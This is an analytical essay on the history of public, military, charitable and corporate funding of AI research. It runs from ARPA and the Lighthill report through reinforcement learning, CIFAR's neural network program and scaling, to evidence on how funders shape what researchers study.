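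The link between this research and present-day AI is weaker. Researchers at ARPA's laboratories mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Today's systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their internal connections. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes the two approaches as rivals in a sixty-year battle, which the symbolic approach was winning in the 1960s. ARPA's money built leading computer science departments and trained many of the people in them, but it also strengthened the symbolic approach, which later fell behind.

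### When public funders wanted quick results

ARPA became less patient after 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over its computing office. He gave AI its own line in the budget, which he had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. That same year, amid public anger about military influence on universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if it had "direct and apparent" usefulness to a specific military function. The main AI laboratories received nearly as much money as before, but they had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

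In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to software that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system at least came close to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers judged the program a failure. The agency dropped a planned second stage.

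IBM kept working on speech, so in this case a company was more patient than the government. James and Janet Baker joined IBM from Carnegie Mellon in 1975, bringing a method based on the probability that one word follows another. They left four years later because they thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler products. Their next employer, a subsidiary of Exxon, gave up on speech recognition within three years. The Bakers then founded Dragon Systems, which won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, after the agency returned to speech research. Dragon released its program for dictating natural speech in 1997, 22 years after the Bakers finished their doctorates.

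In 1973, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's science funding council. He argued that programs that solved toy problems would fail on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search would grow explosively. He was especially critical of robotics. Lighthill was not an expert in AI, but his point about search was serious, and researchers had made extravagant promises. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, reports that British AI research decreased greatly in response.

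Historians and researchers disagree about Lighthill's influence in the United States. An American panel raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics and into research with a definite military purpose. But the computer scientist Saul Amarel said that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA returned to funding AI on a large scale in 1983, with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing Initiative. It wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts, as well as much faster hardware. The three target applications were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry.

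The National Research Council gives figures for all federal funding of AI research in the program's early years. They are not adjusted for inflation.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, Defense Department | $32 million | $51 million |
| Basic research, other agencies | $12 million | $35 million |
| Applied research, including Strategic Computing | $62 million | $188 million |
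| Total | $106 million | $274 million |

The demand for military results changed the balance of AI research, and the new program was officially for applied work. Even so, the amount of basic research nearly doubled.

The program did not produce the promised machine intelligence. Contractors struggled to meet their milestones. Many companies bought expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, but some found that a small change in working practices made the rules obsolete. Start-ups that built expensive computers for running LISP collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up.

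DARPA tried at least eight ways of managing the program, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book about the program. After about 1990, what was left of the program became part of a government effort to build supercomputers and networks. The reviewer still thinks calling the program a failure would be misleading. For example, Carnegie Mellon's DARPA-funded work on self-driving vehicles continued into the 1990s. One of the university's computer systems drove a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Washington to San Diego, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated summary of federally funded work.

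### Reinforcement learning

A much smaller military project had more influence on today's AI. In 1977 the Air Force began paying a group at the University of Massachusetts to examine a theory by Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist. Klopf thought that each brain cell acts to get as much reward as it can. The group hired Andrew Barto, who had finished his doctorate in 1975, and Richard Sutton soon joined him as a graduate student.

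The Air Force asked only for annual reports and a final report. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2025) recalls being under no pressure to publish, go to conferences or attend faculty meetings. He told Communications of the ACM, in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, that he did not have to teach for five years and that the professors in charge of the project left him and his collaborator alone.

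They rejected parts of Klopf's theory but noticed that it differed from most machine learning of the time, which needed examples of correct answers. In what became known as reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives only a score, so it can learn tasks for which nobody knows the right answer.

The difficulty is that rewards often come late. A program that wins a board game after 60 moves needs to work out which of them helped. Sutton's solution, temporal-difference learning, was to learn from changes in the program's own predictions. In its simplest form, the program updates its estimate V of how good a position is with this rule:

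new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates its chance at 70%. With α at 0.1, γ at 1 and no reward until the end of the game, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. It can therefore learn from every move without waiting for the game to end.

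#### Who paid for it

The NSF supported the work after the Air Force did. Neurotree's *Andrew G. Barto*, a partial list of Barto's federal grants, begins in 1984 and gives no amounts. The early grant titles refer to animal learning, neural networks and the control of machinery, and "reinforcement learning" first appears in a title in 1992. It probably helped that Barto could apply to several agencies and programs, because he could present an unfashionable idea as a contribution to psychology or engineering.

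The support was not steady. In Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), Barto said he sometimes could not get funding because his topic was out of fashion. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* presents a smoother history, in which a series of grants sustained the research until the recent boom. It also leaves out the corporate contribution. Sutton worked for about a decade at the telephone company GTE's laboratories, and published his best-known paper on temporal-difference learning there in 1988.

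Companies eventually found major uses for the method. Google DeepMind combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AI companies now use it to train chatbots. In March 2025, Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, which comes with a $1 million prize funded by Google.

Someone else would probably have revived the idea eventually. In 1948, Alan Turing had proposed a machine that learned from pleasure and pain, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had used a similar method in a checkers program. But few people were working on the idea in 1977, and probably no company would have paid two beginners to study it for five years. An ordinary review panel might have refused too. The project went ahead because Klopf persuaded the Air Force to pay for a test of his own theory, an arrangement most funding agencies would regard as a conflict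 of interest.

### Neural networks and the Canadian program

Neural networks were also out of fashion for much of this period. Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, when money for AI was scarce in Britain, and soon moved to California. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, an efficient way to train neural networks. They thanked the US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for funding.

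Backpropagation compares a network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate, in a single pass, how a small change to each connection would affect the error. A cruder way to train a network is to change one connection slightly and keep the change if the answers improve. In a network with 60 million connections, trying each connection once this way would take 60 million tests.

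In 1987 Hinton moved to the University of Toronto. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that receives much of its money from governments, had offered him a fellowship. According to CIFAR, he says the offer was part of the reason he came. He also disliked relying on the military, which paid for much of American AI research. The Canadian government's main funder of science and engineering also supported him.

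During the 1990s, other methods outperformed neural networks on the modest amounts of data then available. Most computer scientists still dismissed neural computation in 2004, when CIFAR agreed to fund a program on it led by Geoffrey Hinton. Mel Silverman, who recommended the program, was a physician. CIFAR spent about $10 million over ten years on the group, which began with some 15 researchers. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, lists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among the early members. They later shared a Turing Award with Hinton.

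The program also trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told Toronto Life that Hinton's laboratory had about ten students in the early 2000s and that they saw themselves as outsiders.

#### ImageNet and AlexNet

Neural networks needed far more data to perform well. Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs, at Princeton in 2007. Federal reviewers saw little merit in the project, and agencies turned down her grant applications. She relied instead on university support, corporate research grants and a colleague's NSF grant, and paid people online to label the pictures. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the Navy and other federal agencies had funded. The government therefore helped pay for ImageNet indirectly.

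In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered ImageNet's annual contest with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Each program could make five guesses about what a picture showed. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable connections and trained in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games.

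This result persuaded the large technology companies to invest heavily in neural networks. Money for Canadian research followed. Hinton reports that the Vector Institute, which opened in Toronto in 2017, quickly raised about $110 million from governments and $80 million from industry. The total was 19 times what CIFAR's program had spent in its first ten years, when few others would support the work.

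The breakthrough might have come almost as soon without the Toronto group. A Swiss laboratory was already using graphics cards to train neural networks, and won a contest for recognizing traffic signs in 2011. But that laboratory depended on public money too. Withdrawing one grant might have delayed AlexNet by a year or two, but without any public support for neural networks, the delay would probably have been much longer.

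### What companies paid for

Bell Labs did some of the most important work on neural networks while they were unpopular. LeCun joined in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto, and developed networks that recognized handwritten digits. AlexNet later used the same basic design. The US Postal Service supplied the early training data, which came from zip codes on American mail. Banks used the technology to read checks, and LeCun has estimated that it once handled 10% to 20% of all checks written in the United States.

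The research remained vulnerable despite that success. When AT&T split into three companies in the mid-1990s, LeCun's team and the check-reading product went to different companies. Bell Labs had backed both neural networks and a rival method, the support vector machine, at least while AT&T was rich. Support vector machines became more popular than neural networks in the 1990s.

The graphics chips that trained AlexNet existed because millions of people bought video games. Nvidia spent heavily to make them faster, and in 2007 released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for other calculations. No research agency could have matched gamers' spending. But according to the National Research Council, the basic methods for shading three-dimensional images came from defense-funded research in the 1960s and entered consumer products only in the 1990s. Ian Buck, who led the development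 of CUDA, had worked on a forerunner at Stanford with support from DARPA and chip companies.

Google's largest contribution was the transformer, which eight researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train. A transformer uses a technique called attention to weigh every word against every other word at once, so graphics chips can do many of the calculations in parallel. Bengio's publicly supported group in Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014, but kept the word-by-word processing that Google later removed. Academics might well have taken the same step within a few years, but Google had translation products to improve and plenty of chips to test the idea on.

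Companies funded almost all of the expensive work of scaling up language models. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a model's prediction error fell as the model grew. The error was proportional to *N* to the power −0.076, where *N* is the number of adjustable connections, provided the model had enough data and computing power. Making a model ten times larger therefore cut the error by about 16%. This gave OpenAI reason to expect that a much more expensive model would be better before paying for one. Its models grew from 1.5 billion connections in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020. Universities could not afford training runs that large, and public agencies were not offering to pay for them.

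The discovery that larger models improve predictably counts as foundational research, since much later work has built on it. A private company funded the work and published it, which let competitors learn from it. This doesn't fit easily with a simple division in which governments fund foundational research and companies fund products.

### What the successes leave out

The people who tell this history already know which ideas worked. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that reasoned by logic. It spent more than $400 million, and companies found little use for the machines. The project was long-term, ambitious and publicly funded, as advocates of public research recommend, but it used the wrong approach. If logic-based computers had succeeded, people would now cite the project as proof of government foresight and might never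 mention CIFAR's program.

To judge CIFAR's $10 million fairly, we would have to count similar bets that failed. If a funder backs 50 unusual research programs at $10 million each and only one succeeds, that success cost $500 million. We should also count only the benefits that would not have come anyway. Suppose the successful idea is worth $100 billion a year. If someone else would have found it a year later, the funding produced about $100 billion in benefits. If someone else would have found it a day later, the funding produced about $270 million, which is less than the 50 programs cost.

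With these invented numbers, bringing the idea forward by two days would repay the whole $500 million. Such funding can therefore be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds, when a success is worth this much. But nobody knows how many days public money saved, and the calculation assumes that getting AI sooner is a benefit.

It is easier to argue that small grants kept people in a field. Barto and Sutton needed salaries and time more than expensive equipment, and Hinton's students in Toronto learned skills that hardly any company taught. When companies suddenly wanted neural networks after 2012, they found few trained people. Hinton cites a newspaper report that new PhDs in the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. This fits the finding by Arora and his co-authors that established companies respond more to the supply of PhD graduates than to published papers. It also suggests that a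 funder can do a lot for an unpopular field if it supports a few dozen people for many years.

### What "Funding a Revolution" got right

The best-known assessment of public funding for computing is the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). It found that federal agencies had provided roughly 70% of the money for university research in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976. More than half of the papers cited in computing patent applications acknowledged government support.

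The National Research Council concluded that government money worked because it mostly complemented corporate research. Agencies paid for long-term work that companies could not sustain, large systems that brought many researchers together, and the development of ideas that corporate laboratories had started but not pursued. The council also credited the variety of funding agencies and their willingness to change projects as results came in. It admitted that no one can tell from history what would have happened without federal support.

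Its chapter on AI shows how hard it is to recognize a success early. By 1999 Barto and Sutton had worked on reinforcement learning for two decades and had published the field's standard textbook, but the chapter does not mention reinforcement learning, and it mentions neural networks only in passing. Its main success stories are speech recognition and expert systems. An official who used the chapter to choose the next AI grants would have had little reason to fund reinforcement learning or neural networks, the two approaches that mattered most later.

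But the National Research Council's general advice has held up better than the examples. It recommended supporting competing approaches, "even those outside the mainstream", because nobody had predicted that statistical methods would win in speech recognition. The later success of neural networks and reinforcement learning is good evidence for this advice.

The claim that industry cannot sustain long-term fundamental research has held up less well, because Google and OpenAI have funded a great deal of it since 2012. The 1999 study partly anticipated this, noting that dominant companies such as AT&T, IBM and later Microsoft tended to support the most fundamental research. Google had a similar position in internet search. But Google and OpenAI made their largest investments after AlexNet had shown that neural networks worked. Before then, companies had supported the approach only occasionally.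 Public agencies and a Canadian charity did more to keep it going, though their support was not always reliable either.

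## How funders shape what AI researchers study

CIFAR kept a small group of neural network researchers going by paying for them when few others would. Choosing projects is the most visible way for a funder to influence research, but large AI companies have other ways too. There are four main routes:

- Funders choose projects, paying for some proposals and turning others down.
- Companies control the computing power and data that researchers need for certain questions.
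- Companies hire researchers away from universities, where they would have chosen more of their own questions and trained students.
- Funders help to set the standards by which researchers judge each other's work, for example by sponsoring conferences.

The case for public funding relies on the premise that the source of funding affects what researchers study. Most people find this easy to believe, but it is hard to test.

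### Selection and causation

Suppose a search-engine company funds 50 computer scientists, and 40 of them study search. The money may have drawn some of them to the topic (causation), or the company may have chosen people who already worked on it (what economists call selection). A list of the company's grants would look the same in both cases.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change what a field studies. If company money leads researchers to change topic, public money might draw them back. But if companies mostly fund people who already study the topics they want, such as search, those people would continue that work without the grants, though with fewer assistants.

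Funders can change what a field publishes by choosing which researchers to support, even if no researcher changes topic. Imagine 100 researchers who each publish one paper a year. Half of them study how a product's design harms people, and half study how people misuse the product. A company funds 25 of the misuse researchers, who hire assistants and each start publishing three papers a year. The field now produces 50 papers a year on design and 100 on misuse.

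### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

The most direct evidence on how much money it takes to change what scientists study comes from medicine. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also calls for applications on topics it wants more people to study. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used scientists' responses to these calls to estimate the amount needed, and found that even a small change in direction takes a substantial amount. Scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*.

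In an earlier draft, Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called "a qualitatively small difference", required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints that draft's abstract. A secondhand summary, the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, gives a much smaller premium of about 65%. The published version's abstract has no figure that would show which estimate is right. The summary also reports that many scientists went back to their main interests when the grant ended.

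Targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, since Myers estimated that more productive scientists pursued them. But his results suggest that a modest targeted grant will mostly go to people who already work on something similar. That should apply to a company's research gifts as much as to a small government program. Recruiting students may be cheaper because they have less to give up.

AI researchers may also change topics more easily than medical scientists, who often need new equipment and laboratory techniques to do so. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, grew from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The study identified these papers by keywords, so some of the growth may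 be old work under a new label. Even so, many researchers changed topics within two years. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause of such a quick change than research grants, which suggests that a company can redirect a field by building something that many researchers want to study.

### When federal money falls

In 2004 DARPA's budget for university research in computer science fell from $214 million to $123 million. The government gave as one reason for the cut the growth of corporate funding, which it treated as a substitute for public funding.

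In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues tested how cuts in federal funding affect researchers. They used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone each grant paid. They looked for narrow federal programs whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered, because a temporary drop is more likely to come from budget politics than from a field running out of good ideas. They compared about 1,300 people who depended on 61 such programs with about 16,700 people whose programs had no large cut.

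After a funding cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%, which made up for only part of the loss. Researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of the average. But their chance of appearing on a patent roughly doubled, from a very low base. The extra patents tended to be less cited and useful in fewer fields.

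The researchers' patent output did not fall, although a shortage of money alone should have reduced it, so the economists think the source of the money mattered too. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or commercialize their results, while company contracts typically give the sponsor broad rights. When researchers' patents went to a private company, that company was also funding the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

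This is good causal evidence that who pays affects what university researchers produce. It is less direct evidence about which topics they choose, because the economists measured how basic and how open the research was, not what it was about. The amount of money and its source also changed together, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. The publication data came from PubMed, a biomedical database, and may not describe computer scientists well. AI researchers publish quickly and often openly even when they work for companies, so the effect on openness might be smaller for them.

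### Public agencies and foundations

Public funders can also impose their preferences abruptly. Ithaka S+R's *Federal Funding Cuts and Research Universities* reports that entire fields, such as LGBTQ+ health, have lost all their federal funding. If Myers is right about how hard it is to change topics, many researchers in these fields will do less research instead of moving to subjects the government prefers.

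In computing, agencies influence topics less directly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, though its total funding held steady. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Money is also becoming more concentrated. In a survey of 57 American computing departments and schools, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed.

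Allen and Taufer, both professors, worry about how funding affects researchers' choices. Universities often treat grants as a sign of excellence when deciding whom to promote, so a young professor may study what agencies will fund instead of what seems most important. Universities may also hire people and buy equipment in areas where they expect large federal programs, such as AI and quantum computing. Short deadlines add to the problem. The Genesis Mission opened a $293 million call in March 2026 with the first applications due about six weeks later, which favored existing teams.

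These concerns are reasonable, but they come mainly from the professors' own experience. The professors present them as questions for the field and call for surveys to find out how common the problem is. The NSF figures do show that competition has become harsher. Since review panels already tend to mark down unusual proposals, a lower success rate probably makes applicants more cautious.

Foundations have less money than governments, and their influence depends more on how they spend it. CIFAR backed people who already believed in neural networks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did not tie its money to a topic, and the biologists it funded moved into subjects new to them. Comparing the Hughes result with Myers's suggests that giving scientists freedom and time may change their topics more easily than a call for proposals does, although the funder cannot then choose the new topic.

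### Who pays for AI papers

Companies fund a small share of AI papers, which suggests that grants are not the main way they influence AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022.

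| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | References to the ten most-cited fields | Average age of references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 77% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 75% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 72% | 5.03 years |

The evidence that company-funded research is insular looks weak. The researchers call it insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than the rest of the field does, but the difference is only about 2%. Publicly funded papers and papers with no funder favored papers in their own group even more. Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields and slightly newer work, but the references in publicly funded papers were only about seven weeks older on average.

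The difference in citations is much larger, though funding may not be the cause. Companies may pick strong researchers, and they release widely used software whose papers get many citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and interpret this to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

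Acknowledgements also miss a lot of support, because authors forget to name funders and a company may provide chips or data instead of money. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, because it was missing from the database. The fall after 2020 may mean that companies were publishing more on their own websites, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4.

More recently, Hao and colleagues found that among foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024 that named a type of funder, about 85% named a government, 29% a company and 10% a foundation (some named more than one). In the earlier study, companies supported about 16% of the papers with any funding. Their share may have grown, but the two studies counted papers differently, and only about 15% of the foundation-model papers named their funders.

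So governments remain the main named funders of published AI research, at least up to 2024. Neither study covers the research that companies keep to themselves, which may be most of what they do. But if companies strongly influence what academics study, they probably do so mostly through means other than grants.

### Whether company research is narrower

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), first released in 2020, tries to measure the range of topics that AI researchers study. It uses papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share work before journals accept it. An algorithm sorted words from the abstracts into several hundred topics, based on which words tended to appear together.

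One of their measures of diversity takes every pair of topics, multiplies the two topics' shares of the field by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

diversity = sum of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

Suppose a field has two topics with a distance of 0.8. If each has half of the papers, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.07. If the shares stay equal but the topics are nearly the same, with a distance of 0.1, diversity is 0.025. A field therefore scores highly when its researchers spread their effort across very different topics.

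By this measure, diversity in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stayed roughly flat from 2017, although some of the researchers' further tests showed a decline. In samples of equal size, papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on every measure the researchers tried. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the efficient use of graphics chips. Academics did relatively more on health and on the legal and ethical effects of AI. Companies were also over-represented in research on adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool a model, so they did not simply avoid studying their products' weaknesses.

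The pattern was less clear for individual organizations. The researchers compared 188 of them, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Only 5 of the 18 estimates showed a statistically significant difference, at the 5% level, between companies and other organizations. Some of the organizations with the narrowest research were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

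Those universities also collaborate most with companies, and 60% of the company papers had at least one academic partner. Company money and equipment may have narrowed the universities' research, but it is just as possible that leading researchers everywhere were drawn to deep learning because it worked so well. Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it does not establish cause.

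In some economic models, a field becomes too narrow even without corporate influence. Everyone benefits if a researcher keeps working on an alternative method in case the main one fails, but that researcher gets little of the benefit and may publish less. This appropriability problem affects professors as well as companies. Governments may not correct it, because officials also prefer to support whatever looks most promising now.

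More variety is not always better. Klinger and colleagues accept that some academics may stick to older methods out of habit, or because they lack the skills or hardware for newer ones. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, who found that company teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive as well as highly cited.

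The data are also old, ending before ChatGPT's release and before the full importance of Google DeepMind's work on protein structures was clear. That work solved a problem that had frustrated biochemists for half a century, in a part of science that companies supposedly neglected. Two of the company's scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, as Chesterman and Loy (2026) recount in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. One such case does not disprove the average pattern, but the 2020 list of neglected topics is a poor guide to what companies neglect today.

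### Computing power and data

The limits that computing power puts on academics' questions are easier to see. Papers in Hao and colleagues' sample typically used four graphics chips, and at least half of each year's projects used four or fewer. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text or images, and those papers used significantly more chips. About 49% studied how finished models behave or how to run them, and 36% studied how to adapt them.

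Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers with similar results. A typical respondent could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from a university. A researcher with four chips can't retrain a frontier model to test how a change in its training data would affect it. Selection effects can't explain this limit, because it applies even to researchers who want to do the experiment.

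How far this limit distorts the rest of the field is much less certain. Hao and colleagues found no strong relationship between computing resources and whether a paper's senior author worked at a university or a company. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to attract more citations, but rich institutions also have famous researchers, which may explain some of the difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading conferences on language processing, reached the conclusion in its title. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) notes that some academic teams have reproduced companies' advances with limited resources.

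The hardware figures are unreliable. Only about one in six papers reported how many chips the researchers used. When Hao's team surveyed first authors, 46% of those whose papers gave a number had used more than they reported, often for experiments left out of the final paper.

Companies also widen academics' choices when they share models. Academics in Hao's sample most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. Researchers could study those models in ways that a closed product does not allow. But Meta decided whether to release them, so academic research on the inner workings of large models depended partly on its business strategy. Data about how people use chatbots is even harder to get, because the companies that run them hold most of it.

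Public agencies offer a partial alternative. The NSF's pilot program for a shared national AI resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. But on the country's existing shared research computers, the universities that do the most research have used about three-quarters of the computing time. Sharing hardware may therefore help researchers who already have computing resources more than those who have almost none.

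### Researchers who move to companies

Companies have hired a large share of academic AI researchers. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), who found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and about 70% in 2020. The number of AI professors companies hired each year rose eightfold from 2006. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also found that companies' share of papers at leading conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and their share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

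These figures show who employs researchers, but it is less clear how employers affect the topics researchers study. People who join a company usually have to work on things it cares about, and the company can object to their conclusions. Klinger and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led research on AI ethics at Google and lost their jobs after the company opposed a paper on the risks of large language models. But people who want to build large models are also more likely to take such jobs, so some would have studied the same things at a university if the chips had been available.

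When a professor leaves, students also lose a supervisor, and fewer people remain to sustain an unfashionable subject. If Hinton had left Toronto for a bank in 2003, his few students would have had little reason to keep working on neural networks.

Arora and his co-authors found that established companies gain from university research mainly by hiring PhD graduates, so the movement of graduates into industry is one way public science produces benefits. It becomes a problem when companies hire so many people that universities can no longer train the next group. The 70% figure is not enough to determine whether AI has reached that point, which also depends on how many graduates universities produce and how many they need to replace their staff. The figures also stop in 2020, before the recent boom.

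### The standards by which researchers judge work

Researchers also consider what their colleagues will admire when they choose topics. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences to find out what that is. Half the papers were from 2008 and 2009, and half were from 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the main sections and labeled more than 3,500 sentences according to what the authors presented as good about their work.

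"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Of these papers, 96% cited performance as a merit of the work and 84% cited efficiency. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and just one discussed possible harms in any detail. Between the two periods, the share of papers with a company employee among the authors rose from 24% to 55%. When funding is also counted, 79% of the later papers had ties to companies, almost as many as had ties to universities.

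Birhane and colleagues argue that the field's values tend to favor those who are already powerful. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes one way this could happen. If the field prizes performance and larger models usually perform better, researchers will keep moving towards larger models, which few people outside big companies can afford to train.

The explanation is plausible, but these results don't establish that companies created the standards. Academics had their own reasons to value measurable performance, and Fei-Fei Li, a university researcher, built ImageNet. The reading also involved judgment, and pairs of readers showed only moderate agreement on which values a paper contained, though they agreed more about whether it mentioned social needs or harms. The finding on harms is probably out of date. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis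 of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss their work's broader effects in 2020.

Companies are close to the institutions that judge research, but this route has the weakest evidence of the four. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues write that large technology companies sponsor all the major machine learning conferences. Seven of the twelve members of the NeurIPS board in 2025 had corporate affiliations. The article by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues is partly a call to action, and it suggests that researchers consider refusing money from these companies. It gives no evidence that board members or sponsors affected which papers the conference accepted. The 2020 study of industry involvement did not measure such effects either, and said only that "one can assume" that corporate ties mostly affect research agendas.

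### A comparison with social media research

Research on social media is a useful comparison because a few companies control the data and some findings could embarrass them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

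They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any. The definition is broad enough that a grant from Google counts even if the paper is about Twitter. But the search relied on public records, which missed most of the funding that journal editors listed on their own CVs. Only about a fifth of the authors had ties, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

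The same people often judged other researchers' work. Of the papers with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with recent company ties. About 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals published also had such ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with company ties. This is better evidence about standards than AI researchers have for their own field, but it does not show that editors with ties made different decisions.

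The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics. Company ties were unusually common in studies of why people share misinformation, many of which tested responses to false headlines, and unusually rare in studies of how platforms shape what spreads. This is what we would expect if companies preferred research that puts the responsibility on users. The platform studies were each cited about twice as often as a typical misinformation study, so scientists did not seem to find them less interesting.

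But company ties were about as common in research on mental health, another topic that could embarrass the companies, as in the field as a whole. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them. They also cannot tell whether ties help scientists become prominent or companies seek out prominent scientists.

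Some AI research is less exposed to this problem, because anyone can study a model that a company has released for download. Research on the most capable closed models is closer to the social media case. Klinger and colleagues suggested a better test, which is to follow individual researchers and see whether their topics change after they start working with a company. A public funder who wants more research on a neglected question doesn't need to wait for the result, because paying independent people who already want to study the question would produce more work on it whether companies changed researchers' minds or just backed the ones they liked.

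## Whether AI capabilities research still needs public money

American AI companies raised $285.9 billion from private investors in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Federal agencies committed about $20.4 billion to AI from 2013 to 2024. With so much private money available, the case for publicly funding capabilities research depends on whether companies leave valuable work undone and whether more of that work would benefit people.

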